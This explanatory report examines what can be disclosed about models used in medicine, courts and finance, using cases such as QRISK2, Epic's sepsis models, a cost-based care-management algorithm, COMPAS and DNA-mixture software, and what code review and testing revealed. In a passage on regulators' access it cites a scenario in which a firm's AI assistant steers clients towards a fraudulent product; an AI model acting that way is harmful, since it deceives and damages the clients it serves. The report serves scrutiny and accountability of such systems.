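# Access to source code and documentation for AI models used in professional decisions, and the limits of inspecting them

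## What can be disclosed about a model, and to whom?

A model is a computer program that takes the facts of a case and returns a score, a category or a piece of text. Doctors, lawyers, forensic scientists, bankers and officials use models in work for which they are accountable to patients, clients, courts or regulators. Most did not build the model they use, and many are not allowed to inspect it. Access to a model can mean reading its source code, having a copy of the numbers it learned from data, or reading its developers' documentation of how they built and tested it.

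For example, when a general practitioner (GP) in England opens a patient's file in SystmOne, a record system from the company TPP, a calculator named QRISK2 automatically uses data from the file to estimate the patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. If the figure exceeds 10% and changes in lifestyle have not helped, national guidance recommends offering a statin, but the GP has to decide whether to act on the number.

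In April 2016 TPP found that QRISK2 scores were wrong for some patients, and might have been since 2009. In a letter to practices, published by the doctors' magazine Pulse as *In full: Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*, NHS England attributed the error to "code mapping", the step that turns entries in the medical record into inputs for the calculator. Up to 270,000 patients were affected, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). The UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, MHRA (2016), reported that scores could have been too high or too low and judged the overall risk to be low. NHS England also thought the average difference between the wrong and correct scores was small. The main danger was to patients whose wrong score put them on the other side of a treatment threshold.

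The error was not in the QRISK2 formula, so a doctor could not have found it by studying the formula. It did not affect GPs who cleared the form and typed the values in by hand, or anyone who used QRISK2 online.

Many clinicians depend on a vendor in the same way. ONC, the US government's office for health technology, reported, based on a survey, that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI working with their electronic record system in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplied the record system. In their own checks, 82% had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias, though only 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias.

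### What an owner could disclose

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* separates three things a person might know about a program: which method it follows, how the code carries out that method, and what happened on one particular run, with its own data and hardware. In the QRISK2 case, the method was right, but the code around it had an error that appeared only when the calculator took its inputs from the record. A model's owner also holds material about how the model was developed and how well it works.

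| Item | What it is | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The method, which someone can describe without the code | Whether the method suits the question, and which factors it leaves out |
| Source code | The instructions programmers wrote, in a form people can read | Whether the program really carries out the method, and what else it does |
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training, which together with its code fix how it responds to an input | In a small model, how much each factor counts; in any model, how it behaves when an outsider runs it |
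| Training data | The past cases from which the model learned | Which kinds of people are missing, and which old mistakes or prejudices the model may have absorbed |
| Documentation | Written information about purpose, data, tests, limits and changes; a short standard form is a model card | What the makers intended the model for, and where they advise against using it |
| Test results | Comparisons of the model's answers with the truth | How often it errs, in which direction and for whom |
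| Change log | A dated list of versions | Whether today's model is the one somebody tested last year |
| Record of a single decision | The inputs, version and output for one case | Whether the model worked from the right facts |

Test results are probably the least risky of these for an owner to release. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that owners should publish an "error profile" showing how often a model raises false alarms and misses real cases, both for the whole population and for each sizeable group within it. For a heart-risk score, a false alarm means prescribing an unnecessary statin, and a miss means failing to prescribe a needed one. Publishing these rates would not help a competitor copy the model.

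One objection to requiring disclosure of a model's error rates is that the owner may not know them, since a prediction of ten-year risk, for example, takes ten years to check. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an owner who cannot produce even an estimate has failed a minimum standard, and that anyone can immediately see how a model's outcomes are distributed across groups. The second point is weaker, because a heart-risk score should treat old and young people differently. Cofone and Strandburg allow for this by letting the owner rebut the presumption that a marked disparity creates.

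The last two rows of the table are easy to neglect until something goes wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) considers how an investigator would reconstruct a harmful decision. If the provider has silently updated the model since then, an outsider who repeats the question may be testing a different model, and no established method yet lets the outsider prove which version gave the original answer. The record of a language model's decision has to include the prompt, any standing instructions, the documents the system retrieved and the actions it took. Some of this is lost within moments unless someone has arranged to save it.

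Auditors usually describe access by broad category. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's internals, but definitions of it differ. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the training data; *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes weights, training procedure and source code but typically not the data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes code, data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. An audit described only as "white-box" may therefore not have involved reading any code, so anyone relying on it needs to see a list of what the auditors received.

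### What "seeing the code" means for different models

Some programs consist of rules written by hand, such as TPP's reports for finding the patients affected by the QRISK2 fault. One report picked out people who were not taking a statin, whose old score was below 20% and whose new score was 20% or higher. Anyone who reads that rule knows what the program will do with any patient, provided its input data are correct.

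A small statistical model has a short list of factors and a weight for each, which its makers worked out from past cases. QRISK2 is one example, and so is part of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) describes the COMPAS score for violent reoffending as the result of an equation that weighs a history of violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and level of education. The code for such an equation only multiplies and adds. Nearly everything a critic would want to dispute is in the choice of factors and the size of the weights, and both would fit on a page.

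The source code of a large neural network explains even less about its output. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale (2025)* describes Comet, a family of models trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patient records. Given a patient's history, Comet generates many possible futures, one event after another, and uses them to estimate the probability of an outcome such as a stroke. Its developers took the network's design from Qwen2, an existing language model, and started training from random numbers. The code that defines the network was therefore much the same before training, when the output was noise, as it was afterwards. What Comet learned about illness is in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. One of the smaller versions has 119 million of them, and none is labelled to explain what it does.

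The three kinds of program can be used to answer the same question. Epic, the record-system company behind Comet, now calls the model Curiosity and intends it to estimate many things, including the kind of heart risk that QRISK2 estimates. Epic reports that Curiosity did better than single-purpose models in most of 78 tests. Twenty healthcare organisations have been working to validate it before Epic builds it into its record system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. A doctor may see a percentage on the screen from either model, but a request to "see the code" would get her the substance of QRISK2 and very little of Curiosity.

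### Why a model may be opaque

A model is opaque to a person who cannot see or understand how it works, so a program that its engineers understand can still be opaque to the doctor who uses it. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced opacity to three sources. A company or a state may keep the model secret. The person looking may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the model may have learned its method from data, on such a scale that the mathematics does not correspond to any steps of human reasoning and even a skilled reader cannot follow it.

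Chesterman's division of opacity into proprietary, complex and natural is similar to Burrell's, except in the middle category. Burrell's middle category covers readers who never learned to read code, while Chesterman's covers systems that different people have added to over the years until only specialists can follow them. A GP could not follow the system in either case. A hired expert would have no trouble with the first kind of opacity but may have to work hard at the second.

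Disclosure can make a secret model understandable if the model is simple. A Wisconsin judge cited Eric Loomis's COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis and his lawyer could see the scores but not how the program had reached them, because the vendor regarded the algorithm as a trade secret. Yet the vendor's own manual compares the method to the way a car insurer estimates the risk of an accident. An order to produce the equation would have let anyone with a grounding in statistics understand most of it.

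Disclosure alone does not overcome a lack of skill. If TPP had sent every practice the SystmOne source code, the GPs would have been no better off until somebody read it for them. Disclosing the weights of a large learned model does not make it understandable either, because the engineers who already have them also struggle to understand it. Chesterman concludes that such systems may need new forms of explanation, or that people may have to accept some machine decisions without an explanation or keep certain decisions away from machines.

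Cofone and Strandburg think owners overstate this last kind of opacity. The owner chose the type of model, they point out, and a more explainable one often performs nearly as well. Even when nobody can follow the computation, the owner can disclose the model's objective, its training data and its errors. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone distinguishes "hard to explain fully" from "impossible to scrutinise at all."

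This is right, but Chesterman's question is about the reasons for a particular decision. Error rates help someone decide whether to rely on a model across many cases, but they do not explain its answer in any one of them. Chesterman notes that medicine often manages without such explanations, since regulators approve drugs on the strength of clinical trials even when nobody knows quite how the drugs work. A judge, however, owes a defendant reasons for his own sentence, and results from other defendants' cases do not provide them.

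### Who receives the information

After the QRISK2 fault, the information people received depended on their role. The public got a short notice from the MHRA advising patients to keep taking their medicines. Practices got reports that sorted their affected patients into four groups, gave each patient a new score and advised whom to review first. The MHRA and the health service's data centre were more closely involved and helped to produce new code mappings. Nobody published the SystmOne source code, and a busy GP would have had no use for it.

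Cofone and Strandburg propose planning such arrangements in advance and matching each kind of information to an audience. They start from disclosure to the public, their "gold standard", but depart from it for two reasons. The public includes competitors, who might copy a model, and the people it scores, who might manipulate their answers to get a better result. Also, most members of the public cannot use code. Disclosing error profiles and the spread of outcomes raises no concern about copying or manipulation, so those can go to everyone.

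The dispute over nH Predict shows how much such figures can reveal. A subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used the tool to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Cofone recounts that a Senate investigation found the insurer's refusals of such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to the patients' lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The reversal rate is not the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal, but it would still have been ample reason to investigate, and it could be calculated without the source code.

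The professional who uses the tool needs more practical information: what its makers intended it for, which patients' data it was trained on, where it performs poorly, and which inputs it used for the current patient. Her employer may already hold some of this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the usual position of an organisation that runs somebody else's model as "grey-box" access, meaning that it has the logs, prompts and settings but not the weights or training data. A hospital with this access could show a doctor the record of a single decision even if the vendor discloses nothing further.

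An expert who promises confidentiality can see much more. In a lawsuit, a court may issue a protective order that restricts trade secrets to the other side's lawyers and experts, or the judge may examine the material in private. Outside court, an independent auditor can get similar access by signing a non-disclosure agreement. Disclosure can also cover more than code. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on how its internal AI review board works.

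A regulator can receive detailed validation studies that a vendor would never publish, but it sometimes has the least access of anyone involved. In a scenario that Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through, a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm holds the logs and the provider holds the weights, while the outside regulator sees only the assistant's outputs. To see more, the regulator needs the provider's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

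When experts and regulators inspect a model on others' behalf, the doctor or the defendant has to trust a report on material they are not allowed to see. Cofone and Strandburg warn that whoever pays an auditor may influence the findings, and that a sound review may require two kinds of expertise. A review of a heart-risk model, for example, may need a data scientist to find mistakes in the software and a cardiologist to judge which of them would hurt a patient.

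## Why would a professional need to see how a model was built?

The usual argument for letting doctors see how a model was built, even when an expert or a regulator has already examined it, starts from their responsibility for the decisions they make with it. A GP who prescribes a statin based on a risk score has made the decision herself, and a patient who is harmed will complain about her, not the formula. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter on automated advice in the professions from a book edited by Kevin Werbach, warns that new tools can reduce people's control over their work and still leave them with the blame when a system fails.

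Responsibility for a decision does not by itself show that a professional needs to see how a model was built. A doctor is responsible for the drugs she prescribes, though she has never inspected the factory. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a physician needs reliable knowledge that a treatment is likely to benefit the patient before she is justified in giving it. Responsibility therefore gives her a claim to evidence, but whether the evidence must include how the model was built depends on what can go wrong without that information.

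### The vendor's accuracy figures

A vendor's figures may not mean what a hospital thinks they mean. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors find hard to recognise early. Epic released the model in 2018 as a statistical formula with a weight for each factor. The model recalculates a score for every hospital patient every 15 minutes and sets off an alert if the score is above a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

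Epic's documentation gave its sepsis prediction model an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked this figure at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared the model's scores with patient outcomes for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%, and the AUC was 0.63.

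At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to the doctors' own vigilance, identifying 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all cases) who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic had calculated its figure correctly, but the Michigan team measured accuracy differently, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out alerts that came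 after a clinician had already acted. A hospital could not have learned this from the AUC alone, but reading how Epic had defined sepsis would have given it reason to expect a lower figure on its own wards.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*, Epic replied in part that Michigan's threshold was low and better suited to a rapid-response team that wants to screen broadly. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. It could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

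Epic also denied that the model was secret. Administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and customers could look up accuracy measurements and information on training. But access alone does not seem to have been enough. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model and could see its formula, yet the problem came to light when researchers at one of them compared the scores with the outcomes.

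The list of inputs still mattered. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, which found an AUC of 0.87 when it counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The formula used antibiotics as a predictor, and the researchers suspected that such data carried clinicians' own suspicions into the score. A doctor who knew that an antibiotic order counted towards the score would have realised that a high score might only reflect her own suspicion of sepsis.

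Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the company had switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also retrain the new version on their own patients. It uses gradient-boosted trees instead of the weighted formula. The program adds up the results of many small decision trees, which is much harder to follow by hand.

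Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently alongside it. This time the vendor's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within the measured range. The researchers had obtained those figures from two Epic employees in an online meeting. The new version did nearly as well (0.80 to 0.90) on predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

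Even when an AUC is correct, a professional needs to know how it was calculated. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got two very different AUCs for the new version of Epic's sepsis model from the same 31,951 stays at hospitals around Boston. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86. When they went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, it was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A vendor could honestly quote the 0.86, but a nurse couldn't tell from it how often the alert would interrupt her for nothing. The researchers tested Epic's general version and expected a locally retrained one to do better.

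### Whether the model suits the patient

A model that works well on average may work badly for a particular patient. The original sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Tuttle and colleagues found that the new version did worse for older patients in the Boston data, with an AUC of 0.86 for those aged 34 to 69 but 0.75 for those over 69, who were also the most likely to develop sepsis.

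A doctor could learn both of these facts from test results, without knowing how Epic built the model. But nobody can test the model on every kind of patient in advance. If a description of the training data shows that it included few patients like hers, she has a reason for caution before any study has tested the model on them.

Some limits are known mainly to the developer. Epic's internal tests showed that the new model's scores vary a great deal in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, so the company recommends disregarding those early scores. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases from their 2026 study because the patients had met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. A doctor who did not know of the recommendation might be reassured by a low score in that first hour.

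### What the model predicts

A score can be accurate, and tested on the right patients, and still mislead its users because it predicts something other than what they care about. American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, hospitals use commercial models to help choose who gets a place. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had information that outsiders rarely get: the model's inputs and outputs, the quantity its makers had trained it to predict, and the patients' later health records.

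The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

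The model used a year of insurance claims, without race as an input, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and it did so accurately. Among the patients it placed in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They pointed to barriers that keep poorer patients from care, and to strained relations between Black patients and the health system. A model that ranks people correctly by cost will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

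Someone reviewing this program line by line could have approved it. Race was absent from the inputs, and the predictions matched the costs they were supposed to match. The target's name would have appeared in the training code, but a reviewer checking the code against its specification would have found no mismatch, because the fault was in the specification. One sentence of documentation stating that the score forecasts next year's spending would have shown the fault to any doctor who read it.

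The researchers tested how much the target mattered by training new models in the same way on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

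Documentation alone would not have been enough, because the industry already knew that such tools used cost. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted it. A reader also had to ask whether cost reflects illness equally well in every group, which is close to a question in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, and someone needed health records to answer it. Cofone and Strandburg add that the people who design or deploy a model may choose a target that suits their own interests, which is another reason to ask. Health systems do want to save money, but in this case the manufacturer's readiness to help suggests an oversight, and the researchers themselves thought cost a reasonable choice on its face.

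The first sepsis model had much the same flaw. In both cases the developers used a record of what the health system had done, whether billing, treating or spending, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was.

### Contesting and explaining a result

A doctor may not notice a wrong score and overrule it. In the care programme, doctors had a say over many of the patients but corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illness at each level of score would have given 26.9%.

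*Shaping Our Tools* argues that professionals need "contestability", the ability to challenge a model's predictions, and that neither open code nor a full explanation guarantees it. In the chapter's example, a model uses 500 factors to class a woman's risk of breast cancer as low, medium or high. A list of all 500 would be useless to her doctor, but if the doctor knew why the model predicted "high" rather than "medium", she could check that reason against what she knows of the patient.

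Much of what a professional needs to know to challenge a score is simple, such as what the score predicts. A doctor who knows that a score predicts health care spending has a specific reason to overrule it for a patient who is plainly ill but seldom sees a doctor. She doesn't need the code or an explanation of the individual score to do that.

Explaining a result to the patient is harder. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems become more accurate and reliable than practitioners, practitioners will have a presumptive duty to align their verdicts with the machine's. If the machine is also a black box, that duty conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together, because the doctor cannot give the reasons for the advice. The conflict is real but perhaps less serious than it sounds, since a doctor can still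 tell a patient how often the model is right for people like him and what the options are, even if she cannot tell him which facts about him led to the result.

Software that generates explanations may not remove the need to see how a model was built. Durán and Jongsma consider a second program that produces a readable account of an opaque model, such as a heatmap or a decision tree. The user then needs a reason to believe that the account is faithful to the model, and unless the second program is itself transparent, the user has the same problem with it. This is a good objection to explanations constructed after the fact, but it doesn't apply to documentation of the target, the inputs and the training data, because people chose those and can write down what they chose.

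### The case for reliability without understanding

The main argument against asking for this much, or more, rests on a comparison with drugs that Chesterman also makes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In a trial of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate, a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not take them.

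On this view, careful testing is what protects patients. If a doctor turns down the more accurate of two models because she cannot follow it, she is putting her wish to understand ahead of her patients' health. Her own judgement is not transparent either, since experienced clinicians often cannot say exactly what in a case made them worry.

Durán and Jongsma also offer a theory, computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in trusting an algorithm's results if evidence from outside the algorithm shows that it is reliable, even if they cannot survey its workings. They think no human could do so anyway, because if a complex program were halted partway through, no one could work out how it had reached that state or predict what it would do next. Epic's two sepsis models fit the theory rather well, since the second is harder to read than the first but did better on every measure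 at all four health systems.

Durán and Jongsma think that a model's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its result, but that she still has to work out with the patient which action is desirable. Two patients with the same reliable estimate of risk may reasonably choose different treatments.

The comparison with drugs also has weak points. A drug trial can show whether patients get better. The 2026 study of Epic's new model measured how well its scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, but the study's design could not show whether fewer patients died. A pill is the same in every hospital, whereas each of the four health systems had retrained its own copy of the model. Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 in the Emory hospitals in Georgia to catch 60% of cases. They also note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing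 them locally. Anyone who thinks proven reliability is what counts should have advised hospitals not to trust the original model until it had been independently tested, and hundreds of hospitals were already using it by the time that happened.

A professional also needs to know what a model is reliable at. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that estimated a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives did. It ranked people with asthma as safer than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight for asthma and correct it. Even someone who judges a model only by its reliability has to know what it predicts. The network seems to have been right about who died under the usual care,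 and the mistake would lie in using it to decide who needed care.

Another reply is that a model affects patients through the doctors who use it. If doctors make better use of a model whose workings they can examine, it could do more good than a slightly more accurate model they cannot examine. Comparing the models' accuracy alone cannot rule this out.

Experts on the sepsis model have mostly asked for evidence, with code as one way to get it. An editorial published with the 2021 study and quoted in Fierce Healthcare warned that hospitals might be unable to test more complex tools themselves. It called on developers either to publish a model's variables, its performance and the settings in which they measured that performance, or to supply code and data on request so that others could check. Singh wanted more open-source models, which outsiders can test easily. The 2026 recommendations are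 that hospitals test the model locally, silence repeated alerts, and have staff sort true alarms from false ones. None of this requires Epic's code, but a hospital does need to know which definition of sepsis Epic used. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a disappointing result comes from its patients or from the definition.

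## What errors has reading the code revealed?

The best documented cases of outsiders reading a vendor's code come from criminal courts. A hospital can stop using a model it doubts, but a defendant has to answer the prosecution's evidence, and a judge can order the vendor to hand over the code. Most of these cases concern programs that interpret mixtures of DNA.

### What DNA-mixture software calculates

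Investigators often find DNA from several people on one object, such as a gun. Analysts examine it at a fixed set of places on the genome, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent, so a mixture from three people can contain up to six. The analysis may miss some alleles, and stray DNA may add others.

The software compares two explanations of the results. On the prosecution's explanation, the suspect is one of the people who left the DNA. On the defence's, other people left all of it. The program calculates how probable the results would be under each explanation and divides the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio (LR):

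LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

E is the DNA results, Hp is the prosecution's explanation and Hd is the defence's. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and one below 1 supports the defence. A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. It does not mean he is 1,000 times more likely to have contributed than not, because that also depends on the other evidence.

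The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios together, so leaving out a locus has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. Mistakes can be hard to notice. A lab can test the program by mixing DNA from known people and checking that contributors get ratios above 1 and everyone else gets ratios below 1. But as Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, experts generally hold that no single ratio is correct, even for a mixture whose contributors are known.

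### The Forensic Statistical Tool

In 2011, New York City's crime lab, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, began using its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). It used FST in about 1,350 cases before switching to a newer program at the start of 2017. For more than five years the lab refused to let defence experts examine the code or even a running copy, saying the program was proprietary.

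The refusals ended with a federal gun case. Police had found two guns in the apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying, and FST gave likelihood ratios of 156 for one and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the lab to give the code to the defence, under a protective order that barred lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing it.

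Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a private forensics firm, reviewed the program for the defence and reported a function that the lab had never disclosed. The function added up the population frequencies of the alleles detected at each locus, and if the total reached 97% in any one of four ethnic groups, FST dropped the locus from the calculation. Most people's alleles would appear in such a mixture, so the locus often provides little evidence about who contributed. But if a suspect has an allele that is missing from the mixture, that suggests he did not contribute, and FST would have discarded that evidence without telling the user.

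The function dated from the program's first months. Soon after the lab started using FST, its staff discovered a mathematical problem that could skew results, so they took the program offline and had part of it rewritten. They ran a "performance check" on the new version but did not repeat the full validation or inform the state commission that had approved the program. A lab official later said they did not need to inform the commission because the method had not changed.

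In October 2017 Caproni lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code. This allowed Matthews and colleagues to measure the function's effect. They ran FST with and without the function on the lab's 439 validation mixtures and found that the function dropped loci in 104 of them (24%). They then made 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixtures. In 36 of these, the function changed the result's grade on the lab's verbal scale, which runs from "limited" to "very strong" support.

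The researchers also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. In five of these 28,000 comparisons, the function led FST to implicate somebody it would otherwise have cleared. About as many changed in the opposite direction, and the total number of people wrongly implicated was 23 with or without the function. But it tended to raise the ratios of people who had not contributed and lower the ratios of those who had, which made the program slightly less accurate for both. The function was unlikely to harm any particular defendant, but defendants would have had no way of knowing if it had harmed them.

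*Examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, co-written by developers of a rival program, STRmix, also found that dropping a locus could help or harm the suspect. In three-person mixtures, dropping a locus with six different alleles favoured the suspect on average, and dropping one with five worked against him.

The official response was mild. Elson's 2021 filing for New Jersey prosecutors, *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, reports that New York's DNA subcommittee found no merit in complaints about the lab's science. The lab said it had replaced FST to keep up with FBI standards. In *United States v. Jones* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to admit FST evidence after a five-day hearing on the method.

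Accounts differ on how Adams's team found the function. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* presents it as discovered the first time a defence expert read the code. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing*, quote an email from Adams saying that his team ran one of the lab's validation samples, taken from a pen, on their own copy of FST and got a different ratio from the one the lab had reported. The team traced the difference to three missing loci, which should have had ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. These multiply to about 2.2, so leaving them out favoured the suspect in this sample.

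So a test seems to have revealed the problem, and reading the code seems to have explained it. But the defence could run the test only because the court had given them the program. Without the code, they would have had an unexplained mismatch in one sample and could not have told how many others were affected. Buckleton and colleagues accept that someone could also have found the function by reading the code, since a comment just above it states what it does.

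### The Alcotest breath tester

New Jersey's review of the Alcotest 7110, which police used to measure drivers' blood alcohol, is a better example of an error found in code. Twenty drivers charged with drunk driving had challenged the device in *State v. Chun*. After its manufacturer, Draeger, joined the case in 2007, the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the defendants to examine the source code. The court had them propose an independent software house to do the work, and limited the analysis to whether two versions of the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests.

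The court accepted in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) that the Alcotest's software contained a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than will fit. The Alcotest normally takes two breath samples, and takes a third only if the first two disagree too much. The error could make the final alcohol figure wrong when there was a third sample. The printed report still gave every individual measurement correctly, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the result in every pending case with three samples. It also required Draeger to correct the error.

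The court found that someone had disabled a feature that would shut the machine down after a catastrophic fault, and ordered the state to restore it. It rejected complaints about two deliberate choices in the software. One adjusted readings upward as the machine's fuel cell aged, and the other gave more weight to the later part of a breath, which comes from deeper in the lungs. The defendants' experts also criticised the programming style, but the court thought most of these objections theoretical and noted that an exhaustive review had found few actual errors.

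Testing could have found the buffer overflow, but only if the tester had given the machine two conflicting samples and then a third, and had calculated the correct result from the printed measurements. A check that stopped after two good samples would always have missed it. The court also ordered that future reports print the software version, which would let a lawyer see whether a client's test used the version that experts had reviewed.

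Reviewing the code did not protect drivers from every fault. Upturn's *Amicus Brief in New Jersey v. Pickett* (2020), a filing by a nonprofit that favours code review, reports that in 2018 the same court held that more than 20,000 breath-test cases needed reopening. The problem was in how the machines had been calibrated, which nobody could have seen in the code.

### The faults in STRmix

Government scientists in New Zealand and Australia developed STRmix, the program that replaced FST in New York. By November 2024, 89 American laboratory systems were using it, according to the Monmouth County Prosecutor's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025). STRmix's developers publish a *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, which describes fifteen coding faults that affected the likelihood ratio.

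STRmix makes random choices as it searches for combinations of people who could explain a DNA mixture, and it generates those choices from a starting number, or seed. Early versions calculated the seed by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour was zero, so every analysis started then used the same seed, zero. Another fault counted the suspect's alleles twice in some calculations. An outside laboratory found it by repeating the arithmetic by hand.

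Analysts in Queensland found the best known fault in December 2014, when they noticed that STRmix gave slightly different likelihood ratios for the same person in an ordinary run and in a database search. The developers found the cause and released a corrected version within two weeks. The fault appeared only in rare circumstances, and was more likely when an analyst had overestimated how many people were in the DNA mixture. The developers had inadvertently encouraged overestimates by suggesting that it was safer to guess too high than too low.

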